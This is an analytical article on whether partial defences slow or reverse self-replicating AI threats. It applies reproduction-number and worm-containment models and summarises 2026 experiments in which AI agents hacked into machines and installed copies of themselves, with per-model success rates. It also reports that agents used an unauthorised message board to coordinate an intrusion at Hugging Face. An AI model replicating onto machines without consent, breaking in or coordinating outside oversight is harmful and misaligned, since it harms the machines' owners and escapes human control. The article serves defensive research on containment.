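# Partial measures that slow but do not reverse a self-amplifying AI threat

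## The replacement threshold and how it came to be applied to AI

A self-amplifying threat is one whose current size drives its growth. Infectious disease is the familiar example, since each new patient can infect others. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, grow in a similar way. In 2026 several research groups described AI systems in the same terms, some because the systems could set up copies of themselves and others because unsafe behaviour could spread from one running system to another.

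Suppose an AI copies itself onto computers whose owners never agreed to host it, and each copy sets up two more before someone finds it and shuts it down. Starting from one copy, the tenth round of copying produces 1,024. If defenders adopt a measure, such as quicker detection, that cuts the average from 2 to 1.5, the tenth round produces only about 58 copies, but the population is still growing and passes 1,024 in the eighteenth round. If the measure instead cut the average to 0.9, a hundred starting copies would shrink to about 35 by the tenth round.

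The average in this picture is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases, copies or failures that each one causes before it is removed. The replacement threshold is R equal to 1, where each case causes one new case on average. The threat grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. A partial measure slows growth but leaves R above 1, as the cut from 2 to 1.5 does. A reversing measure, which may be several measures acting together, brings R below 1.

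### Reproduction number and speed

R measures how many successors each case produces, but not how quickly. The speed of growth also depends on the generation interval, the average time between a case arising and causing the next one. The growth rate, r, combines both into the proportional change in the size of the threat per unit of time. At a constant growth rate, the threat doubles every 0.69/r units of time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

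If every case took the same time, T, to produce its successors, r would equal the natural logarithm of R, divided by T. This formula can be checked against the Covid-19 model of March 2020. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) assumed an initial R of 2.4 and an average generation interval of 6.5 days. With those numbers, the formula gives a doubling time of 5.1 days, close to the five-day doubling time the paper used for the arrival of early infections. The formula is approximate because some cases produce successors sooner than others, and the early ones speed up growth.

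The removal rate is the share of active cases that defenders shut down or clean, or that disappear for other reasons, per unit of time. It matters because a case that lasts longer has more chances to cause others. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, set out the bookkeeping for a population of AI systems. Let q be the chance that one system's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number it adds when it succeeds, μ the share of systems lost during the time of one attempt, and τ the length of an attempt. Each system then adds κq others per attempt on average, against a loss of μ, so the growth rate is

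r = (κq − μ)/τ.

A system with a risk μ of removal per attempt lasts 1/μ attempts on average and adds κq/μ others in that time. This ratio is R, although Crawley and Tanaka do not use the symbol. Their condition for growth, that q must exceed μ/κ, is equivalent to R being above 1. The length of an attempt affects the growth rate but not R.

Some invented values show how far apart the two quantities can lie:

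| Added per system per attempt (κq) | Share lost per attempt (μ) | Length of attempt (τ) | R | Size of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 hour | 2 | doubles in about 7 hours |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 30 days | 2 | doubles in about 7 months |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 hour | 1.1 | doubles in about 3 days |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 1 hour | 0.9 | halves in about 3 days |

Two threats with the same R can thus double in hours or in months, and a threat barely above the threshold can grow faster than one with a much higher R. R determines whether a threat grows or shrinks, but defenders can infer little from it about how long they have to respond.

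The two quantities are sometimes linked in practice. If a copy survives ten hours on average and needs five hours to set up each new one, R is 2. A measure that doubles the set-up time to ten hours brings R down to 1 if defenders keep finding copies at the same hourly rate. But if defenders find copies by detecting their attempts to replicate, slower attempts also mean slower discovery. R then stays at 2 and only the doubling time lengthens. Whether a measure that slows copying is partial or reversing can therefore depend on what triggers removal.

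R is also an average, and chance matters while numbers are small. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) treats AI agents that start other agents as a branching process. In this model, a population with R above 1 may still die out early, while one with R at or below 1 always dies out eventually.

### From epidemics to computer viruses

Kermack and McKendrick (1927) gave the threshold idea its classic form in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, where they asked whether an epidemic ends only when nobody susceptible is left. They divided a population into people who were susceptible, people who were ill, and people who had recovered or died. In the simplest version of their model, new infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number who are ill, and removals by recovery or death are proportional to the number who are ill.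 The epidemic can therefore grow only while the density of susceptible people exceeds the removal rate divided by the infectivity rate. Below that density, an ill person is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else.

An epidemic starts to decline once infection has reduced the density of susceptible people to the threshold, so many people may escape it. For a population slightly above the threshold, Kermack and McKendrick calculated that the epidemic would infect about twice the excess over the threshold. If the threshold density were 1,000 and the population density 1,100, roughly 200 people would fall ill and 900 would not. They also pointed out that near the threshold a small rise in infectivity can set off a large epidemic. Similarly, a modest measure can prevent an outbreak if R is only just above 1, but it would leave a threat with an R of 5 still growing.

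Kermack and McKendrick stated their result in terms of population density. The modern version, that infections rise while R is above 1, is a translation of it. MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model* credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with bringing the model back to prominence in 1979 after decades of neglect. The model assumes that a single infection gives complete immunity, so an epidemic reduces the number of people left to infect. That assumption needs checking whenever the model is applied to another field.

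Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White dropped that assumption when they applied the idea to computers in *Directed-graph epidemiological models of computer viruses* (1991). *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021) restates their threshold as 1/k for a network in which every machine has k neighbours. An infection persists if its rate of spread along each link, divided by the rate at which infected machines are cured, exceeds 1/k. With ten neighbours per machine, a virus can persist if it spreads along each link at just over a tenth of the cure rate.

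White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, later gave a plainer account of the IBM group's models. An infected machine has some chance each day of infecting another, which they called the virus's birth rate, and some chance of being discovered and cleaned, which they called its death rate. A cleaned machine can be infected again. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the virus spread and then levelled off once new infections balanced removals. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and died out.

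The group could compare the models with six years of incident records covering several hundred thousand PCs. Thousands of viruses existed for the DOS operating system, but fewer than 10% of them had appeared in a real incident. IBM's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributed this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Even the successful ones took months or years to become widespread, which White and colleagues attributed to people mostly exchanging software with the same few others. Under those conditions, growth can be closer to linear than exponential.

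Their account of the Brain virus shows how R can fall without anyone trying to lower it. Brain spread when people started their computers from infected diskettes, and it became rare as hard disks became standard and people stopped doing so. White and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the early part of that decline, but the mechanism is plausible. R depends on a threat's environment as well as on the threat itself, and that environment includes the shape of the network. Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reported that Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded in 2001 that the structure of the internet removes the threshold that limits ordinary epidemics.

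### Mitigation and suppression

Public health has separate names for measures that reverse an epidemic and measures that only slow it. In Imperial College's Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues call a strategy suppression if it aims to reduce R below 1, so that case numbers fall, and mitigation if it aims to slow the spread by reducing R, "but not to below 1".

The distinction applies to AI more easily than the reasons for choosing mitigation do. In the mitigation strategy that Ferguson and colleagues described, immunity builds up as people recover and eventually brings the epidemic down, so the measures only have to limit the harm until then. The IBM group's computers acquired no immunity, and the viruses on them settled at a plateau. For an AI threat, something else would have to take the place of immunity, such as repairs to the weaknesses that let copies in, and the threat's growth would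 not guarantee that those repairs are made.

### What counts as a case in AI systems

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code and commands. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone with the files that store them and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish these files for download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and sell access. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. It plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans again.

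A developer can cut off an agent that depends on its servers, but not one that runs an open-weight model on computers an intruder has taken over. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a worm and tested it on an isolated network. It ran its model on captured machines that had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that commonly run such models. No single machine controlled the worm, so defenders would have to find the copies wherever they were.

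The threat takes two main forms. In one, an AI system copies itself onto new machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed models transferring weights and the surrounding software to another computer, where a successful copy could repeat the process. A replicator is a system that can set up a working copy of itself that can do the same.

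An estimate of R is meaningful only once the rule for counting cases is fixed. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help to add more, which excludes unused weights on a disk and captured machines on which nothing runs. They also count a controlling agent and its helpers as one unit when they act as one system. That rule is hard to apply to the worm that Guan and colleagues built, in which captured machines without a GPU sent their queries to a model on another captured machine. Each of these machines extended the worm's reach, which is a reason to count it as a separate case. But several might stop working if defenders found the machine that hosted the model, which is a reason to count them together.

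The same experiment gives a rough estimate of the generation interval. In seven-day runs, the longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations, or about 1.4 days per generation. The true average could be longer, because the longest chain may run through the copies that replicated fastest. It could also be shorter, because the small test network may have run short of new targets before the week ended.

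The other form is agent contagion, in which a running agent reads another agent's unsafe instructions or plans in a message or shared file, adopts them and passes them on. This happens without installing anything or changing any weights. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposed an epidemic model of this process after OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A case in the epidemic model is one agent session, a single continuing run of an agent with its own context, that has entered an unsafe state. Other sessions of the same AI model can be running safely at the same time.

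An unsafe session is removed when it corrects itself or when operators isolate or reset it. If all agents are alike, R is the number of times an unsafe session hands its plan to another before removal, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts it. Five handoffs with a 30% chance of adoption give an R of 1.5. Defenders could bring that below 1 by halving the rate of handoffs, the chance of adoption, or the time before removal. Wu and colleagues caution that R has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be obtained from a test of whether agents adopt a plan once. In their model, too, a session that has returned to normal can become unsafe again.

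The two forms can overlap, because a replicating population may also recruit agents that are already running. R may also change as a population grows. Crawley and Tanaka argue that cooperating agents can have a critical population size, below which they decline and above which they grow. An R below 1 is not yet elimination, which requires that no active cases remain and none are arriving from outside. But even in the simple case of copies that make copies, it is hard to say what a measure has achieved if it cuts R from 2 to 1.5, defenders can get R no lower for now, and the population is still growing.

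## How much time a partial measure buys

The delay from a partial measure can be calculated from two rates. The copying rate, b, is the average number of new copies that each active copy sets up per day, and d is the removal rate. These correspond to κq/τ and μ/τ in Crawley and Tanaka's growth equation, so r = b − d and R = b/d. They also count an existing AI system that joins the population as a gain, and a copy that uses up its computing budget or loses its access as a loss, just like one that defenders shut down.

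While both rates stay constant, N₀ copies become N₀ multiplied by e^(rt) after t days. The time it takes to reach K copies is therefore

t = ln(K/N₀)/r.

Suppose that b is 0.45 and d is 0.10 a day. Each copy then lasts ten days on average and sets up 4.5 others, and the population grows from 100 copies to a million in about 26 days. Different measures change that time by very different amounts:

| Measure | b | d | R | Days from 100 copies to a million |
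|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Delete 90% of the copies once | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 33 |
| Double the removal rate | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 37 |
| Halve the copying rate | 0.225 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 74 |
| Cut the copying rate by 75% | 0.1125 | 0.10 | 1.125 | 737 |
| Cut the copying rate by 80% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 | never (halves every 69 days) |

Halving the copying rate delays the population reaching a million by 47 days but doesn't prevent it, because R is still 2.25. To reverse the growth, defenders would have to cut the copying rate b by more than about 78%, to below 0.10. Doubling the removal rate has the same effect on R as halving the copying rate but adds a delay of only 11 days, because copies are then both made and removed faster.

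Further cuts in copying also add more delay as the threshold gets closer. The first 50% cut adds 47 days, and the next 25 percentage points add almost two years. This is because r is the difference between two rates, and when they are nearly equal, a small change in either makes a large proportional change in r. Forecasts therefore become sensitive to small errors in the rates. With the 75% cut in place, the population would need about 13 months to reach a million if the true removal rate were 0.09, and about ten years if it were 0.11. A defender is unlikely to know the removal rate that precisely.

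A partial measure gains less time the later it starts. Halving the copying rate gains 47 days when there are 100 copies, but only 12 when there are already 100,000, because most of the doublings have happened by then.

All of this assumes constant rates, as Crawley and Tanaka do in their simplest model. But they note that scarce computing resources would reduce the number of systems added, and that a larger population might be easier to detect. Both effects would slow growth as numbers rise.

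### Deleting copies once

Mass deletion usually achieves less than lowering the copying rate, though it looks far more impressive. Deleting 90% of the copies sets the population back by the time it takes to grow tenfold, which is ln(10)/0.35, or 6.6 days, at a growth rate of 0.35 per day. Deleting 99% sets it back 13 days. The survivors copy themselves at the old rate, so the delay is the same whether the deletion happens at a thousand copies or at a hundred thousand.

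The exception is a deletion that leaves so few copies that they and all their descendants may die out by chance. At these rates, the line from a single surviving copy has a 22% chance of dying out. With ten survivors, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than one in three million.

Repeated deletions amount to a higher removal rate, and they can bring R below 1 if they are frequent enough. If defenders deleted 90% of the copies every seven days, the population would still grow by about 16% from one deletion to the next, but if they did it every six days, the population would shrink by about 18% each time. This assumes that each round works as well as the first, which is doubtful if the surviving copies are the hardest to find.

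Travel restrictions during epidemics are a close parallel. Restricting travel out of an affected region reduces the number of infected people who reach other places, but the epidemic within the region keeps growing as before. Even if the restriction stays in force, it only divides the growing number of infected travelers by a constant. The resulting delay is the logarithm of that constant, divided by the growth rate, the same as for a deletion.

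Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, used a global model that included airline data to estimate how long travel reductions delay an epidemic's spread. Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40% after the international alert over the new influenza. In the model, that drop delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than three days on average. The disease parameters they used imply growth of about 18% a day, for which the logarithmic formula gives a delay of 2.8 days. They estimated that a 90% reduction would have delayed those first cases by around two weeks, too little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

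Other models mostly agree, with one exception. The systematic review *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* lists results by Scalia Tomba and Wallinga, who calculated delays of 11.5, 23 and 35 days for cuts of 90%, 99% and 99.9% in imported cases. Each further tenfold cut adds nearly the same delay. The review also lists a model by Hollingsworth and colleagues in which a 90% restriction on air travel delayed spread by 13 days and a 99% restriction delayed it by 133. The formula would give only 26 days for the 99% restriction, probably because it assumes endless exponential growth at the source, whereas a real epidemic peaks and declines. If very few people travel, the epidemic may be largely over at its source before anyone carries it abroad.

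*The effect of travel restrictions* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) compared travel limits with a lasting cut in the rate at which Covid-19 spread. It estimated that the travel ban around Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, and that cutting traffic to and from mainland China by 90% would have delayed the epidemic there by two weeks at most. In its moderate scenario, reducing transmission by a quarter moved the projected peak from late April or early May to late June. This was also a partial measure, since it lowered R only from about 2.6 to about 1.9, but it acted on every round of infection.

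### Slowing a threat that nobody removes

A throttle limits how fast a threat can spread. Its effect depends on whether anything is also removing active copies. If nothing is, d is zero and r equals b. In the example, the population would then grow from 100 to a million in about 20 days. Cutting copying by 90% would stretch this to 205 days, and cutting it by 99% to more than five years. But r would remain above zero under any throttle short of a complete block. R has no finite value in this case, because no copy ever stops producing others.

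With the original removal rate of 0.10 a day, the same 90% throttle reverses the growth. The copying rate falls to 0.045 a day, below the removal rate, so the population halves about every 13 days.

Models of fast computer worms often leave out removal, because a worm can finish spreading before many machines have been cleaned. Code Red, for example, infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours in July 2001 (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, *Internet Quarantine*, 2003). In a model without removal, the time a worm takes to reach a given share of vulnerable machines is inversely proportional to its scanning rate, the number of addresses it tries per unit of time (*Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators*, 2016). Slowing Code Red tenfold would therefore have stretched fourteen hours to about six days. But most of the affected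 machines stayed vulnerable for sixteen days, according to Moore and colleagues, so even a tenfold slowdown would not have left enough time for most repairs unless it had also prompted people to make them sooner.

A larger network gives defenders only a little more time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* shows that the spreading time grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, and estimates it at about seven hours for a worm like Code Red, where each infected machine infects 1.8 others an hour. At that rate, a network with ten times as many machines would add little more than an hour.

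Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, analysed a single measure with and without removal. Their system blocks a machine's traffic as soon as it looks suspicious and lifts the block after a short time, even if nobody has inspected the machine. Because a false alarm blocks a machine only briefly, operators can make the detector more sensitive. In a simulation based on the Slammer worm of January 2003, the system caught an infected machine after five seconds on average and blocked it for ten, so infected machines were blocked about two thirds of the time.

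When no infected machines were being cleaned, the block slowed the simulated worm to about a third of its normal speed, but the worm still infected essentially all of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. When infected machines were also being permanently cleaned (removal), the block lowered R as well as the speed. At the removal rate Zou and colleagues simulated, 1% a second, their formulas give a drop in R from about 7 to about 2.5, so the worm still breaks out. By the same formulas, the block would prevent a major outbreak at removal rates between roughly 2.7% and 7% a second. At lower rates the worm spreads despite the block, and at higher rates removal alone is enough.

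Human staff could not clean machines nearly that fast. But the same arithmetic applies to a threat that takes days to copy itself, and the required removal rates are then much more realistic.

### Measures in combination

The block and the cleaning work together because R is a product. If several measures each stop a share of attempts to spread, and each stops that share of whatever the others let through, the surviving fractions multiply. Take a threat with R equal to 3, with a copying rate of 0.30 and a removal rate of 0.10 a day, and add measures that each block 30% of copying attempts:

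| Measures in place | R | Days from 100 copies to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 46 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 84 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 196 |
| 3 | 1.03 | about 3,200 |
| 4 | 0.72 | never (halves every 25 days) |

Tested alone, each measure would gain 38 days and leave R at 2.1. A defender who required each measure to stop the threat by itself would reject all four, although together they reverse it. The fourth measure added is no more responsible for the reversal than the other three, since the result is the same in any order.

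The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the measures work independently. If all four were filters that recognised the same 30% of attempts, R would stay at 2.1 no matter how many of them were installed. Real measures probably overlap in part. Trials of single measures can't show how much, so defenders would have to test them in combination.

The results of Chinazzi and colleagues suggest that the effects of very different measures can multiply almost exactly. With a 40% cut in travel, their model projected 170 detected cases a day arriving in other countries by 1 March 2020. Raising the travel cut to 90% reduced this to 35, about a fifth. Keeping the travel cut at 40% but lowering transmission by a quarter reduced it to 26, a little under a sixth. Combining the 90% travel cut with the lower transmission reduced it to 5, a thirty-fourth of the original, which is close to the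 product of the separate effects.

The effects of faster removal and slower copying multiply, because doubling the removal rate d halves R. In the first example of this section, halving the copying rate and doubling the removal rate would together bring R from 4.5 to 1.125. A further 12% cut in copying would then reverse the growth, whereas the same cut on its own would gain only about five days.

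*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an analysis of financial trading systems built on language models, applies the same reasoning to instructions that pass between agents. R depends on the number of agents that one message reaches multiplied by the chance that each of them succumbs, so a defender who reduces one can tolerate a higher value of the other. On a forum where every agent reads every post, a message from one of 101 agents reaches the other 100, and the chance of success would have to stay below 1% to keep R below 1. Limiting each message to ten readers would raise that limit to 10%.

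### Speed limits and contact caps

These ideas can be tested in computer security, where researchers proposed two limits on worms that look similar but affect R quite differently. The first limits how fast a machine may contact new machines. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to reach as many different machines as it can, whereas an ordinary one makes fewer connections and often returns to the same machines. A limit on new contacts therefore slows a worm while barely affecting normal use. Moore and colleagues judged that such a throttle could slow a worm by up to ten times if every machine had it, but that the worm would still spread exponentially.

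Twycross and Williamson's *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* describes a version they built that could stop a worm as well as slow it. It let a machine connect freely to the five destinations it had used most recently and put other requests in a queue, releasing requests to one destination each second. If the queue reached 100 requests, the program blocked all further connections. In tests, it took less than a second to stop the Nimda worm from spreading out of an infected machine. The speed limit made the queue fill up, which triggered the block that stopped the worm. A blocked machine can no longer contact others, so it counts as removed when calculating R.

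This defence works only against fast worms. A worm that tries fewer than one new address a second never fills the queue. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the time, an infected machine trying one random address a second would infect another about every three hours. Because new infections start spreading at once, the number of infected machines would double in a little over two hours, and the throttle would not prevent this.

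Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, proposed capping the number of different addresses a machine may contact over several weeks, without limiting how fast it contacts them. Let M be that cap and p the chance that one contact finds a vulnerable machine. An infected machine can then infect at most Mp others on average before it reaches the cap, so R is Mp. Using a branching process, they proved that the worm is certain to die out if and only if M is at most 1/p. That limit is about 11,900 contacts for Code Red, which had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and about 35,800 for Slammer, which had 120,000.

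The cap does not slow a worm. At six contacts a second, the rate Sellke and colleagues used in a simulation, an infected machine reaches a cap of 10,000 contacts in about 28 minutes. At one contact a minute, it would take a week. R is about 0.84 in both cases, so a slow or intermittent worm also dies out, but it takes longer.

A worm that eventually dies out could still infect most of the internet first, so the total number of infections also matters. For a Code Red outbreak starting from ten infected machines, calculations give a 99% probability of fewer than 360 infections in total if each machine is capped at 10,000 different addresses, and a 95% probability of no more than 27 if the cap is 5,000. In a month of records from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 would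 not have interrupted any of them.

The scheme depends on two conditions. The first is that someone takes a machine offline when it reaches the cap and lets it back only after checking that it is clean, with a similar check on every machine at the end of each period. If operators merely reset the counters every month, an infected machine could keep spreading the worm indefinitely, and the cap would greatly slow the worm's growth but not stop it.

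The second condition is that p is small. Sellke and colleagues analysed worms that choose addresses at random, so nearly every contact fails. An attacker that picks its targets well needs far fewer contacts. If one contact in twenty succeeded, the cap would have to be 20, which many ordinary machines would exceed. The large caps calculated for Code Red therefore probably do not apply to AI agents that can examine a network before choosing where to go.

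#### How quickly defenders have to react

Moore and colleagues simulated two kinds of defence to find how fast each would have to respond. With blacklisting, every machine on the network starts refusing traffic from an infected machine at a fixed reaction time after its infection. For a worm like Code Red, making ten contacts a second, a reaction time below 20 minutes kept infections under 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. With any longer reaction time, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine.

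That limit and the contact cap are the same threshold. At ten contacts a second, a machine makes 11,930 contacts in just under 20 minutes, and by then it has infected one other machine on average. Throttling the worm to one contact a second would not reverse its growth, but it would raise the limit on reaction time from 20 minutes to more than three hours. A blacklist that takes an hour to respond would then be fast enough to stop the worm, though it would be too slow against the original.

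The other defence, content filtering, recognises the worm's own traffic and blocks it everywhere at once. A single detection is enough to protect all machines, and the time defenders have to react to Code Red rises to two hours. A faster worm, making 1,000 contacts a second, would leave them about two minutes. These figures assume that every machine takes part and that the worm does not keep changing its appearance.

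Even an instant response can fail to contain a fast worm if its coverage is incomplete. In one simulated scenario, the 100 best-connected networks on the internet filtered traffic, which covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm making 100 contacts a second still infected at least 18% of those machines within a day, however quickly the filters reacted. The filters greatly slowed the worm, but nothing in the simulation cleaned the infected machines. With about 1% of routes open, the number of infected machines would still double roughly every two hours.

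Chance adds further uncertainty. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs, where it happened to hit more vulnerable machines early on. Moore and colleagues therefore based their requirements on the 95th percentile, which seems a sensible precaution for any estimate of how much time a measure will gain.

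### Fewer cases as well as later ones

The delay formula assumes an unlimited supply of new targets. When the supply is limited, a partial measure can also reduce how many people, machines or agents the threat affects. *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* distinguishes the reproduction number, which gives information about an epidemic's final size and endemic level, from the growth rate, which describes its speed. A measure that makes each case take longer to cause the same number of new cases therefore delays the harm without reducing the final total.

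Suppose first that everyone who recovers is immune, and let z be the share of the population that the epidemic eventually infects. If contacts are random, each person receives an average of Rz infectious contacts over the whole epidemic, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). That chance must equal the share who escape, so

1 − z = e^(−Rz).

About 94% of the population is eventually affected at R = 3, and about 58% at R = 1.5. A measure that halves R without reversing growth would in this case spare more than a third of the population.

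The measure has to last, however. If it keeps R at 1.5 until the epidemic ends and defenders then lift it, 42% of the population is still susceptible. R would then be 3 × 0.42, or about 1.25, so a newly arrived case could start a second epidemic. That would bring the total infected to about 74%, still well below the 94% infected without the measure, because an unchecked epidemic infects many people after its peak, when immunity is high enough to make it decline but many cases remain.

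Something similar can happen among AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations in which each agent infected early on passed the virus to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, then fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out.

If recovery gives no immunity, the threat settles at an endemic level instead of burning out. Let i be the share affected at a given time. New cases arise at the rate bi(1 − i), because only contacts with unaffected members count, and removals occur at the rate di. The two balance when

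i = 1 − 1/R.

This formula gives an endemic level of 67% at R = 3, 33% at R = 1.5 and 9% at R = 1.1. Partial measures lower the level only slightly when R is high. For example, halving R from 10 to 5 lowers it from 90% to 80%. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a version of this formula for AI agents that can become infected again after operators reset them.

The choice between the two formulas can depend on how defenders clean infected machines. If they restart a machine without fixing the vulnerability, it can be infected again. At R = 1.5, this would leave about a third of the machines infected at any time, for as long as the threat kept spreading. If defenders also fixed the vulnerability in each machine they cleaned, that machine would be immune to the same attack and the outbreak would eventually end, but only after infecting 58% of the machines.

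## AI copies that spread from machine to machine

In several experiments published in 2026, AI systems copied themselves or other models from one computer to another. The experiments measured how often copying succeeded and how long it took, but they provide very little data on removal because the test networks had no defenders hunting for the copies. R depends on both copying and removal, so the experiments do not settle whether a population of copies would grow outside a laboratory.

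### A worm on a closed network

Guan and colleagues released their AI worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network included servers, workstations and internet-connected devices, and the researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine. Each run started from a single agent and lasted seven days. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4. Some runs reached seven generations.

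An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws stops it. This one examined each machine, worked out an attack for it and changed its approach when an attack failed. Patching a single flaw would therefore protect only the machines that had no other weakness. The worm could also exploit flaws that were not in the model's training data. Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the training data ended. Given public descriptions of those flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

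Only 44% of attempts gained control of a machine, but the worm made up for this because other copies retried machines that earlier attacks had failed to capture. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Even this may overstate its speed, since the agents used a shared pool of GPUs and did not have to get the model running on each captured GPU machine. When Guan and colleagues tested that step separately, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

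These runs do not give a value for R, because nothing removed the copies and R has no finite value without removal. Dividing the 20.4 copies by the 21.4 agents that could have made them (the copies plus the starting agent) gives 0.95, but this does not estimate R. The ratio would be just under 1 for any large outbreak in a closed network, however fast it spread, because every copy has exactly one parent.

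The growth curve is also hard to use. The number of captured machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, then levelled off as the worm reached the difficult targets. If each copy had reproduced at a constant rate, the number would have grown exponentially, but exponential growth is hard to see in a network of 33 machines, which is half full after four doublings.

### Success rates by model

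In an early result from March 2025, Pan and colleagues' system copied itself in 70% of trials using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, as Air and colleagues report. The system had direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the component skills separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access. Keeping access matters for R because it affects how long a copy survives.

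Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. Each agent had to break into a machine with one planted weakness and install a model there. A run succeeded if the new model answered queries. Open-weight models installed copies of themselves, while the closed models, which have no access to their own weights, installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

| Model doing the copying | Release | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
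|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open weights | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open weights | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open weights | 19% | 7% |
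| Qwen3.6-27B | open weights | 33% | 27% |

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, said the new element was the rise within twelve months. The rates probably already understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. For a worm released deliberately, the column without refusals is the better guide, because refusals depended on how the researchers worded the task and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

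The growth of a self-sustaining population depends on the model that gets copied. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a Qwen model, which would succeed 19% of the time if it had to make the next copy. Opus could keep making the copies itself, but then its developer could stop the copying by cutting off access.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. The targets had different weaknesses, so the decline may not mean the copies were getting worse. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of three further machines, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

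Even a 6% success rate could support fast growth if targets were plentiful. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. A copy that made one attempt an hour and never ran out of suitable targets would succeed about once every 17 hours.

### Small models on household devices

The replicators in both studies needed machines with powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman asked whether cheap consumer devices could also host a replicator. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

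Zhou and Freeman first split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of device.

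The third test covered the whole process. The researchers placed a worm on a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step among the open-weight models tested. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

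Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study, says the step that conventional automation can't handle is getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware. It also reports that the model that GLM-5.2 was spreading had only 8 billion parameters. This raises the same question as the Opus result, since a model that size probably could not have continued the spread by itself.

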